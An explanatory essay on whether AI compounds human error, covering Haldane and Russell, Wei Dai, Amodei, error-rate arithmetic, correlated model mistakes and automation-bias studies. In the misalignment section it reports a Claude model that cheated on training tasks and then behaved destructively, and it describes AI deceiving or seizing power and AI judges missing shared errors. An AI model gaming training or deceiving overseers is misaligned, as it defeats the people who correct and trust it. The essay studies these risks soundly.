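# Do powerful AI systems compound the risks of human error?

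## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Several writers have argued that human faults and the faults of artificial intelligence (AI) systems make each other worse. AI systems now write summaries, computer code, letters and plans for people who then decide what to do with them. Some of those people are hurried or prejudiced, a few mean harm, and the systems produce some output that is false or unwanted. A person's mistake or bad purpose reaches further through an AI system, they say, and the system's own errors add to the damage. Scientists and philosophers were already arguing in the 1920s over the underlying worry that new powers are only as good as the people who use them.

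In an invented case, a housing officer in a city council has to decide by five o'clock whether a tower block is fit to live in. The fire inspector's report is 180 pages long, so she asks an AI system for a summary. The inspector approved the main staircase on condition that the council first replace the fire doors, but the summary leaves out the condition. The officer already thinks the tenants exaggerate, and the summary matches what she expected, so she approves the block without opening the report. The council's software then applies her decision to eleven other blocks of the same design.

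A *human flaw* is a mistake, a bias or a bad purpose that a person or organisation brings to a decision, such as the officer's haste or her low opinion of the tenants. A *machine error* is an output or action of an AI system that is false, or that its task and its users did not call for, such as the missing condition. *Leverage* is how much a person can change in the world for a given amount of effort, skill and help from others. The officer has a lot of it, since one signature settles twelve buildings. *Compounding* means that a human flaw and a machine error together do more harm than the two would do separately. The officer's haste would probably have done no harm if the summary had been correct, and the bad summary would only have taken up an afternoon of her time if she had been patient. But a good summary might also have prevented a human mistake, by putting in its first line a condition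 that a tired officer would have missed on page 140.

### The argument in steps

1. People are flawed. They make mistakes, they hold biases, and some of them want to do harm. (Empirical, and hardly anyone disputes it.)
2. AI gives people leverage, flawed people included. (Empirical. The size of the effect is in dispute and differs from task to task.)
3. AI systems err too. (Empirical.)
4. The two faults interact, so that people pass on or enlarge the machine's errors and the machine passes on or enlarges theirs. (Empirical, and open to serious dispute, because two parties who err in different places can also correct each other.)
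5. Human judgement, and the institutions that check it, improve more slowly than the capability of AI. (Partly empirical. Anyone can date a law or a new model, but to call one judgement better than another takes a standard of good judgement.)
6. So the risk to society rises. (A conclusion from the rest.)

The conclusion does not depend on every step. Flawed people with more leverage can do more damage even through a machine that makes no mistakes, because it will carry out a foolish order correctly. Machine error and interaction add to the damage that leverage alone would cause. Risk keeps rising, rather than jumping once, because judgement improves more slowly than leverage grows. If auditors, courts and habits of checking developed as fast as leverage did, risk could stay level.

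The argument also depends on an unstated premise that people who make errors gain more from AI than people who find and repair them. A fire inspector with the same software can check twelve buildings in the time one used to take. If people who find and repair errors gain as much as careless and malicious people do, the conclusion can be false even when all five premises are true.

"Risk rises" can mean two things. The *weak claim* is that total harm can rise as AI grows more capable, whatever happens to the benefits. The *strong claim* is that harm rises faster than benefit, so that further capability leaves society worse off. Only the strong claim contradicts the common view that more knowledge and power are always better.

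A made-up example shows how far the weak and strong claims differ. A council office decides 1,000 housing applications a year by hand and gets 5 per cent wrong, or 950 right and 50 wrong. With AI it decides 10,000 and gets 2 per cent wrong, or 9,800 right and 200 wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but four times as many families suffer a wrong decision, which is enough to support the weak claim. For the strong claim to hold, the 150 additional wrong decisions must outweigh the 8,850 additional right ones, so a wrong decision must do more than 59 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is absurd for a late rent rebate, but it may not be for a staircase without fire doors. The strong claim therefore depends heavily on rare and very large harms, and average error rates do little to settle it.

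### Haldane and Russell

In *Daedalus*, a talk at Cambridge, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) forecast cheap wind power stored as liquid hydrogen, the abolition of disease and children grown outside the womb. He named the talk after the inventor in Greek myth who built wings for himself and his son. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) named his reply *Icarus*, after the son, who flew rashly and died. Russell said he would have liked to agree with Haldane, but long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical.

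Russell starts with animals, arguing that a species in a stable environment reaches a balance between its instincts and its conditions of life, and that a sudden change of conditions upsets this balance. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is hard to get. Dogs inherit that hunger but overeat because their food is easy to get. Science has made many things easy for people in the same way. Russell didn't think overeating was a great danger to people, but he thought over-fighting was.

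He then stated the essay's best-known principle, that science lets the holders of power realise their purposes more fully, which is a gain if those purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. On its own, this principle treats science as a neutral amplifier and supports only the weak claim. Russell reached the strong claim by adding a premise about his own time, that the purposes of the powerful were mostly evil, meaning that they reduced the things people agree are good. He concluded that "at present, science does harm."

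Russell supported the added premise by pointing to national rivalry. The railway, the telegraph and the mass newspaper had let leaders direct whole populations from a centre, and populations organised this way used their new productivity to prepare for war. He did not quantify any of this, and he wrote less than six years after the end of a world war. He also acknowledged that medicine had worked through sanitation and had learned to deal with malaria and yellow fever. The premise may have been right for 1924, but someone would have to check it again before applying it to another period or technology. Since Russell located the harm in the power of rulers, the premise might not hold for a technology that strengthened everyone else.

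Russell worried about mistaken judgement as well as bad purposes. He held that people who are mistaken about their own interest usually harm others more than people who judge it correctly. His example was the early Quaker shopkeepers, who refused on moral grounds to haggle, asked a fixed price and grew rich because customers liked it, though he admitted that he could not remember where he had read this. He also did not expect the inventors of a tool to control its use, because he thought that a reform, once achieved, passes to the average citizen and the average official. He predicted that a government with the power to sterilise people would first use it against "imbecility" and would in time treat opposition to itself as proof of the condition. Russell called the first of these uses most desirable, which illustrates how poor a clever critic's judgement can be.

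Russell's argument included flawed people, leverage and slow moral improvement, but not machine error, which is the part AI adds. A telegraph can delay or garble an order, but an AI system can also draft the order or invent the facts behind it.

Haldane anticipated the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He answered that applied science magnifies injustices until nobody can bear them, and then the average person, whom prophets and poets could never move, puts an end to them. In his example, idealists had called for world unity for centuries without result, but chemists and engineers had forced nations to set up the League of Nations by making war so much worse.

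Events have only partly borne this out. A second, far more destructive war followed within seventeen years, and the states that won it built stronger international bodies but no world government. Haldane had allowed for that. He thought it might take "another world-war or two" to convince the majority, and he saw a fair chance that such a war would make world organisation impossible. If it did, he expected mankind to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, which he said was a negligible time to a geologist.

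His mechanism works only if someone survives to learn the lesson. It suits harms that are visible, repeated and recoverable, such as factory accidents. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that learning from failure is by definition impossible for existential risks, those from which humanity could never recover.

Charles Rubin, a political scientist, asks in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (2005) by what standard people would recognise the magnified injustice as unjust if, as Haldane believed, scientific change remakes morality itself. He concludes that it is too simple to cast Haldane as the optimist and Russell as the pessimist, and that they disagreed about whether moral progress is possible and what it would consist of. The texts support him. Haldane called the prospect hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers", conceding that the outcome depends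 on how fast judgement improves.

Haldane also noticed that a change in the scale of human power can turn good conduct into bad, a point Russell did not develop. Better weapons had turned patriotism from a virtue into a danger to the world, and better hygiene had turned resignation in an epidemic from a religious virtue into an offence. On this view, what counts as a human flaw can change as human power grows. Skimming a report is a harmless habit in someone whose approval affects one building, but it can become a dangerous one when that person's approval affects far more.

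### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, framed the argument in terms of machine learning in two posts from December 2018, which are listed in the forum index *Human-AI Safety*. A system trained on one range of examples often fails when conditions move outside that range, a problem engineers call distributional shift. An opponent can also search for adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary but make the system fail. Dai saw no reason to think that human values lack these weaknesses. People formed their sense of right and wrong in a narrow set of circumstances, and in very different ones their values may give essentially random answers.

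This can happen with AI that does what its users ask. It might bring people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It might also bring pleasures that part of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of video games and social media. A system that helps people find out what they most want could in effect search for inputs that make their judgement fail, and a sincere request for moral advice could produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai granted that new technology would bring new addictions anyway, but he argued that AI would by default speed up such inventions more than it would speed up the understanding of how to handle them.

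He also expected people to use AI to deliberately change one another's values, and thought the attacker would have the easier task. An attacker can measure whether the target has been persuaded, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that distinction for a machine.

Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms that people already have. One reader replied that reflection wanders and is dangerous, and that instinct is the safeguard. He argued that a grand theory of society may require killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and that instinct makes people object. The example is strong, and the twentieth century offers real cases of it. But it involves a merciful instinct, and Russell had traced the danger to other instincts, those of power and rivalry.

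Dai replied that instinct also learned from narrow experience. Suppose a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves its state first, whether she means to resume it, or whether an identical copy is running on the same machine? Instinct gives little help here, and leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default, because it uses resources that could do good elsewhere. Dai ended up somewhat closer to his critic, suggesting that instinct and reflection should check each other. He added that the check often fails, because both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want.

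An AI safety researcher thought the analogy weaker than it looked, because people can notice that a situation is strange and reason about it explicitly, which has served them well far outside the environment in which they evolved. Dai replied that this defence often works against other humans but would probably fail against much stronger persuasion, and he cited cults and Nazism as cases in which humans had already overcome it. Another reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken at all if those values are themselves the standard. The usual answer is to compare what people judge under pressure with what they would stand by after time and discussion. That answer is workable, but it leaves open whose discussion counts and under what conditions. Nobody in the exchange measured anything, and Dai later asked for empirical evidence of how large the problem is.

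### Amodei on institutions

A more recent version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. By "powerful AI" he means a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks, runs as millions of copies and thinks perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

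Amodei's case on misuse relies largely on leverage. The people able to release a plague, for instance, have mostly had long training, promising careers and a great deal to lose, so they have seldom wanted to kill. Amodei expects AI to give that ability to people who do want to. He argues that institutions are slow because AI is so valuable that even simple safety measures struggle to pass, and because competition tempts companies to drop safeguards that raise their costs. He also mentions that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act did pass, and both require large developers to be open about their safety practices. Institutions can evidently act, but whether they act fast enough depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Amodei forecasts that it could be one or two years away, though he says he may be wrong, and a slower arrival would give legislatures and courts more time.

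Amodei accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one. He says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully, and he expects a far better world afterward. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He also names AI companies, with some awkwardness, among those who might abuse the technology.

### The fear of AI with goals of its own

Public discussion of AI risk often concerns *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues ends that conflict with what people want, perhaps by deceiving them or seizing power. The compounding argument does not depend on this. If AI always did exactly what its users asked, there would be no misalignment to fear, but users could still give bad or mistaken orders, and Dai's worry about values would remain. The compounding argument would lose its first premise if users were wise, careful and kind, but misalignment would be as much of a concern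 as before if the AI they used had acquired goals of its own.

The remedies differ accordingly, and reducing one risk can increase another. Training a system to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to disregard human direction, but also more useful to someone with a bad purpose.

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause into misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm; misalignment; and systemic risks, which arise unintentionally as AI spreads through society. They warn that most real risks combine several causes. The housing officer's case, for example, doesn't fit any one category, because she meant no harm, the software had no plan of its own, and the problem would be systemic only if it occurred in many such offices.

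The concerns about human error and misalignment overlap when the people who build and supervise AI make mistakes. Amodei describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in the environments it uses for real training. Researchers told a Claude model not to cheat, then trained it on tasks that left room for cheating. The model cheated and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling it that exploiting the loopholes was welcome because it helped them understand the tasks. Amodei worries that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognise only in retrospect. A developer who overlooked one could compound that mistake by producing a misaligned model, one that behaves worse in general than anyone had asked for.

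Amodei gives a further reason to keep the two together. He argues that developers across the industry share training methods and that those methods may fail in a correlated way, which weakens some people's hope that many AI systems will hold one another in check as people do. *Correlated errors* tend to fall on the same cases, so that one party does not catch the other's. A supervisor who relies on a second AI system to review the first may then have two systems that miss the same errors, and if she is also in a hurry, she may miss them too.

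*The real AI nightmare*, a piece in the Los Angeles Times, argues that the real danger is AI that serves human purposes all too well, and that AI with diverging goals is only one side of the problem. A reader on a discussion forum shared the worry but objected to the word "real" because it treats two aims that depend on each other as competing. He pointed out that nobody can ensure an AI system will treat animals with compassion without first being able to ensure anything at all about how it will behave.

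## When do human and machine errors cancel, add or multiply?

How an organisation divides work between a hurried person and a faulty machine largely determines whether they do more harm together than apart. If the person checks the machine's work, a machine error does damage only when the person misses it. If they do separate steps, a failure by either one spoils the result. Work that reuses its own earlier output is riskier still, because an old error can keep producing new ones.

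### A person who checks a machine

Suppose the council's software recommends whether each flat is fit to let, and an officer approves or reverses each recommendation. Let *m* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong ones that she lets through, and *r* the share of right ones that she reverses. The chance of a wrong final decision is then

*m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·*r*

The term *m*·*a* covers the machine errors she misses, and (1 − *m*)·*r* covers the errors she adds. When there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong recommendation always corrects it. If there are more, she might replace one wrong answer with another, and the formula would underestimate the error rate.

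Suppose the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the officer reverses 2 per cent of its correct recommendations. If she is alert and lets through only 10 per cent of the software's errors, the final error rate is 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 per cent. If she defers to the software and lets through 60 per cent, the rate is 3.0 + 1.9 = 4.9 per cent, which is only one error fewer per thousand decisions than the software would make alone. If she let through more than 62 per cent, the council would make fewer mistakes without her.

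When a machine is accurate enough, even a good checker can introduce more errors than she catches. If the software is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the alert officer is wrong about 2.1 per cent of the time, twice the software's rate, nearly always because she has reversed a correct recommendation. She could reverse fewer by trusting the software more, but people who trust a machine more will probably also miss more of its errors.

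The deferring officer's inattention and the software's errors compound here, and together they make 3 per cent of decisions wrong. That is still less than the 5 per cent the software got wrong on its own. A second check helps because multiplying two chances gives a smaller chance. Human and machine faults can therefore compound in an arrangement that is safer than the machine alone.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, also account for severity. They calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm. Under their assumptions, the second of these equals the chance that someone or something carries out the faulty output. Engineers can reduce that chance directly, for instance by adding a faster off switch or requiring human approval.

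Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error reactivated old code. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure gets through, and combine these with the loss to calculate a 98 per cent chance of failure. But this treats one actual loss as an average, so it illustrates the formula without showing how often such failures happen. Their formula also has no counterpart to *r*. It assumes that harm only follows a machine failure, so oversight can cost money but can never cause a mistake, which leaves out cases like a doctor overruling a correct diagnosis.

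### More decisions

An officer who decides 100 cases by hand and gets 10 per cent wrong makes 10 errors. With the software she signs off 2,000 cases, and if she defers to it she gets 98 wrong. Her error rate has halved, but the number of errors has risen almost tenfold. Staying alert would reduce the number to 48. Vigilance can't bring it back to 10, because that would require an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and she would wrongly reverse the software's decision in 1.9 per cent of cases.

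Whether this is a loss depends on what would have happened to the other 1,900 cases. If other officers would have decided them by hand and also got 10 per cent wrong, there would have been 200 errors in total, so the software has prevented 102. If the families would have stayed on a waiting list, the errors should be compared with the harm of waiting. But if the software has only made it easy to send fines that nobody would otherwise have sent, most of the errors are new harm.

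### Chains and repeated chances

Now suppose the software drafts a repair order, with a 5 per cent chance of error, and the officer copies it into another system by hand, with a 10 per cent chance of error. Nobody checks either step. Both steps are right 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of the time, so 14.5 per cent of orders go wrong, nearly the sum of the two rates. If the officer instead checked the draft as reliably as she copies, missing 10 per cent of its errors, the software's mistakes would spoil only 0.5 per cent of orders, though she might spoil a few more by changing correct drafts.

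The more steps a task has, the more likely it is that at least one will go wrong. If each of twenty steps is 98 per cent reliable, all twenty succeed only 67 per cent of the time. The same applies to an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, unless it or someone else notices a bad step and repairs it.

The chance of at least one failure in *n* independent trials, each with a chance *p* of failing, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 trials is about 63 per cent. The trials could be 100 people using the same tool, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or 100 years, each with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster.

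The number is the same, but the situations differ because years arrive one at a time, which gives people a chance to learn. If they halve the yearly risk every ten years, the chance of a disaster over the century falls from 63 to about 18 per cent, and later years hardly add to it. But a company can give a tool to a hundred people in one afternoon, which leaves no time to learn between the first user and the last.

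The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a single hidden fault decides whether all hundred fail or none do. The chance of at least one failure then drops from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, although the expected number of failures is still one. For a harm that takes only one failure, such as the release of a plague, correlation reduces the risk. For house fires, correlation may be much worse, because a hundred fires in one night would overwhelm a fire brigade that could put out the same number spread over a century.

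### Errors that people and machines share

Correlated errors make checking less effective because *a* is the checker's error rate on the cases the machine got wrong, which may be higher than her ordinary error rate. Suppose the software is wrong on 5 per cent of cases and the officer, working without it, would be wrong on 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of cases. If they never err on the same case, both are wrong on none. If she errs wherever the software does, both are wrong on 5 per cent. Over 2,000 cases, they could therefore share anywhere from 0 to 100 errors without any change in the accuracy of either.

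*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much human and machine judgments of pictures overlap. The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs of things like bears, boats and ovens at four levels of severity, and asked 145 people to name the objects and say how confident they were. Five image-recognition programs did the same task. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs and estimated the correlation between the two members' underlying confidence. It was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines.

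A mixed pair could therefore be more accurate than two people or two machines, even when one member was the weaker performer. Adding a less accurate program to a person sometimes helped more than adding another person. But this advantage held only when the person and machine were fairly close in accuracy, and the calculations showed that it was limited even when the two were uncorrelated. Confidence ratings and corrections for known biases also helped. On the most distorted pictures, using all of this information raised the mixed pairs' accuracy from 63.6 to 74.8 per cent.

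The study gives an idea of how much people and machines can gain when they answer separately and a formula combines their answers. If an officer sees the machine's answer before forming her own, it may sway her and so create the correlation that the experiment had kept out. The programs were also image classifiers that predate today's language models, and a correlation of 0.4 on blurred pictures of bears may not carry over to fire reports.

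Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, treat the same difference as a danger. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and they often admit when they don't know something. A chatbot can make mistakes on any subject, and it states them as confidently as its correct answers. Over centuries, people have developed safeguards such as double-entry bookkeeping and counting surgical instruments, but these prepare them only for human mistakes.

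Both views can be right, depending on how the officer checks the summary. If she reads the fire report herself and then compares her conclusion with the summary, unfamiliar errors are easy to catch because she is unlikely to have made them too. But if she only skims the summary for signs of trouble, they are hard to catch because they show none. So *a* can be high even when the errors that people and machines make separately have little in common.

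### Errors that models share

Replacing a tired officer with a second AI system may be cheap, but it helps only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on large sets of multiple-choice answers. On one public leaderboard with 71 language models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

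Random choice is a low bar for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who both got a question wrong would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But the reason models agree hardly matters when one is used to check another. If the second model repeats the first one's mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, comparing other models' answers with the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with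 about 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be due to error.

Similarity between models is hard to measure because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two models with independent errors that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. An older measure corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two models with the same accuracy instead agree on 91 per cent of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

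Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives each option. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. All of these results came from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues say they show a correlation rather than a cause.

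Fewer errors can slip through overall despite this trend. Suppose an early model errs on 20 per cent of questions and a second model repeats 40 per cent of those errors, so that 8 per cent of all answers are wrong and undetected. If a later model errs on 5 per cent of questions and its checker repeats 80 per cent of those errors, only 4 per cent of answers are wrong and undetected. The second check now catches 20 per cent of errors instead of 60, but fewer get past it. The share of undetected errors falls only if *m* falls by a larger factor than *a* rises, and we can't tell from the similarity scores whether it does.

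Polling more models does not reliably correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer about 98.7 per cent of the time.

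One likely reason AI systems share mistakes is that they are built from the same model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a flaw in a widely used model to a faulty part used in many cars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many AI agents.

### When errors return as inputs

So far each decision has stood alone. Suppose instead that the council's software drafts each year's housing records from last year's. Ten new false entries get in every year, and a share *g* of the old ones survives. If *g* is below 1, the number of false entries settles at 10 / (1 − *g*). That is 20 if staff find and correct half of the old errors each year, and 100 if they correct only a tenth. If they correct none, the number grows by ten a year. If the software also copies false entries into other files, *g* can exceed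 1. At 1.1, the number doubles about every seven years even if nobody adds another mistake.

The software's error rate never changed in this example. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that modest error rates can become a serious weakness when AI erodes an organisation's ability to correct itself.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes such a loop in government. Analysts ask a language model for geopolitical forecasts. Nobody can tell for years whether the forecasts were good, so the analysts come to trust them, and the department spends less on people who could have produced or checked them. Other departments and countries follow. Their decisions become alike, the same oversight leads them all into trouble, and the consequences make the world harder to forecast. Pilditch concludes that the harm would probably grow faster than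 the misuse that started it.

That may happen, but a diagram of arrows can't establish it. Errors also feed on errors in the housing records with *g* at 0.5, and there they settle at a harmless 20. To predict runaway harm, someone would have to show that each round passes on more error than it removes. Most of Pilditch's links are self-reinforcing, and he gives less weight to checks such as an embarrassing failure or a rival department with better forecasts. He also accepts that the same forces could spread good advice if the tools became more accurate than people.

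Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, draw a similar map with six groups of risks. Overworked staff accept more of the machine's output, their skills fade, and they hand over still more work. In systems of several AI agents, one agent's faulty output becomes another's input. Remedies can also backfire, since long explanations of an AI system's reasoning may exhaust the person they were meant to help. The paper calls the strength and direction of these links "largely untested". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires any claim of a cascade to specify the action that starts it, the mechanism that spreads it and the barriers that would have to fail.

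The evidence is better for loops among machines. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write code for 280 security-sensitive tasks while four others reviewed it over several rounds. The researchers then scanned the code for known types of flaw. The reviews reduced security flaws overall, but certain kinds became more common because the agents shared blind spots. In a hiring task, the researchers instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. Its bias spread to the other agents and remained after that agent was removed.

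Ganesh and colleagues also found that scores converged, moved towards the extremes and changed less with each round. Those patterns prove little by themselves, since reviewers approaching the right answer would produce much the same ones. The evidence of harm is the flaws and bias that remained. Neither running the system again nor mixing models from different developers solved the problem. So errors can cancel on average while shared errors compound, and a council that looked only at the average would think its software had simply become safer.

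### When adding AI lowers total harm

Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the final error rate and *S* the average harm of a wrong decision. Adding AI lowers the total harm if *N*·*e*·*S*, plus any harm from cases left undecided, is smaller with AI than without it. Suppose the harm per error stays the same and leaving cases undecided does no harm. An office that uses AI to make twenty times as many decisions then has to cut its error rate to less than a twentieth of what it was to lower the total harm. If it decides the same cases as before, any reduction in the error rate lowers the total harm.

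*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes two standards for a person working with an AI. The lower standard is to do better than the person alone, and the higher is to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Many studies have met the lower standard, mostly because the AI was more accurate than the people, who only had to follow it. Meeting the lower standard is enough to justify using the AI, but only meeting the higher one shows that the person still improves accuracy. There may be legal or ethical reasons to keep the person anyway. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, describe the evidence for the higher standard as mixed and say good results depend on whether people know when to rely on the AI.

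An organisation that wants to know which side of the line it is on needs these numbers:

| Quantity | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Machine error rate (*m*) | Compare a random sample of outputs with answers that people reached independently |
| Errors let through (*a*) | Plant known errors in ordinary work and count the ones that staff miss |
| Right outputs reversed (*r*) | Plant outputs known to be right and count the reversals |
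| Unaided human error rate | Give staff similar cases without the AI |
| Overlap of errors | Have people and machines answer the same cases separately |
| Volume (*N*) | Count the decisions, and find out what would have happened to the extra ones |
| Harm per error (*S*) | Follow up wrong decisions, including the rare and very costly ones |
| Carry-over (*g*) | Trace old errors to see how many survive or spread |

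Rare disasters are the hardest to measure, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If an office has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per decision, since at that rate it would have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster in all 1,000. At 2,000 decisions a year, that risk would produce an average of six disasters a year.

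## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

People who make decisions with the help of AI miss many of its mistakes, even when they are trained to spot them and free to ignore its advice. A check gives little protection if the checker lets through most of the wrong outputs. In several experiments, the share of wrong outputs that people let through (*a* in the checking formula) was well over half.

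*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to stop looking for signs that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, and later among doctors who used computerised advice. A housing officer shows it when she closes a safe building because the software wrongly marks it as dangerous, or when she walks past a broken fire door because the software raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because they distrust machines.

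### The evidence up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Most of the AI systems were older and narrower than current language models.

On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians regard as small (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). An organisation that knew whether its staff or its software was more accurate would therefore, on average, have done better to use that one alone. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, though Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies with this result were more likely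 to be published.

The results varied widely, and much depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were more accurate, the two together did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One team used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. For every hundred reviews, people overruled the AI's right answers four more times than they corrected its wrong ones. When the task was to identify birds from pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. For every hundred pictures, people corrected the AI's wrong answers 17 more times than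 they overruled its right ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. If so, human checkers are least useful on tasks where the machine outperforms them, which are also the tasks where an organisation has most reason to use the machine.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and machine together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but when people wrote or drew something, the pair did 0.19 better. Only 34 of the 370 results concerned creative work, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creative work and decisions probably isn't. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work is easy to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments,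 the person and the machine each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, and their results were promising but inconclusive.

A better model does not always lead to better decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access could have scored much higher by following it more often, so their main problem was probably making too little use of good advice.

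Later results are somewhat better. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work in another randomised trial, and recent studies suggest larger benefits when doctors have had training in AI or the work is organised around collaboration.

### Planted errors in medical advice

An average score mixes cases where the machine was right with cases where it was wrong. To separate them, researchers plant errors in the advice and watch what people do.

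*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

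Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given ordinary advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with ordinary advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice.

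Those scores cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read a faulty recommendation. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

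A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers.

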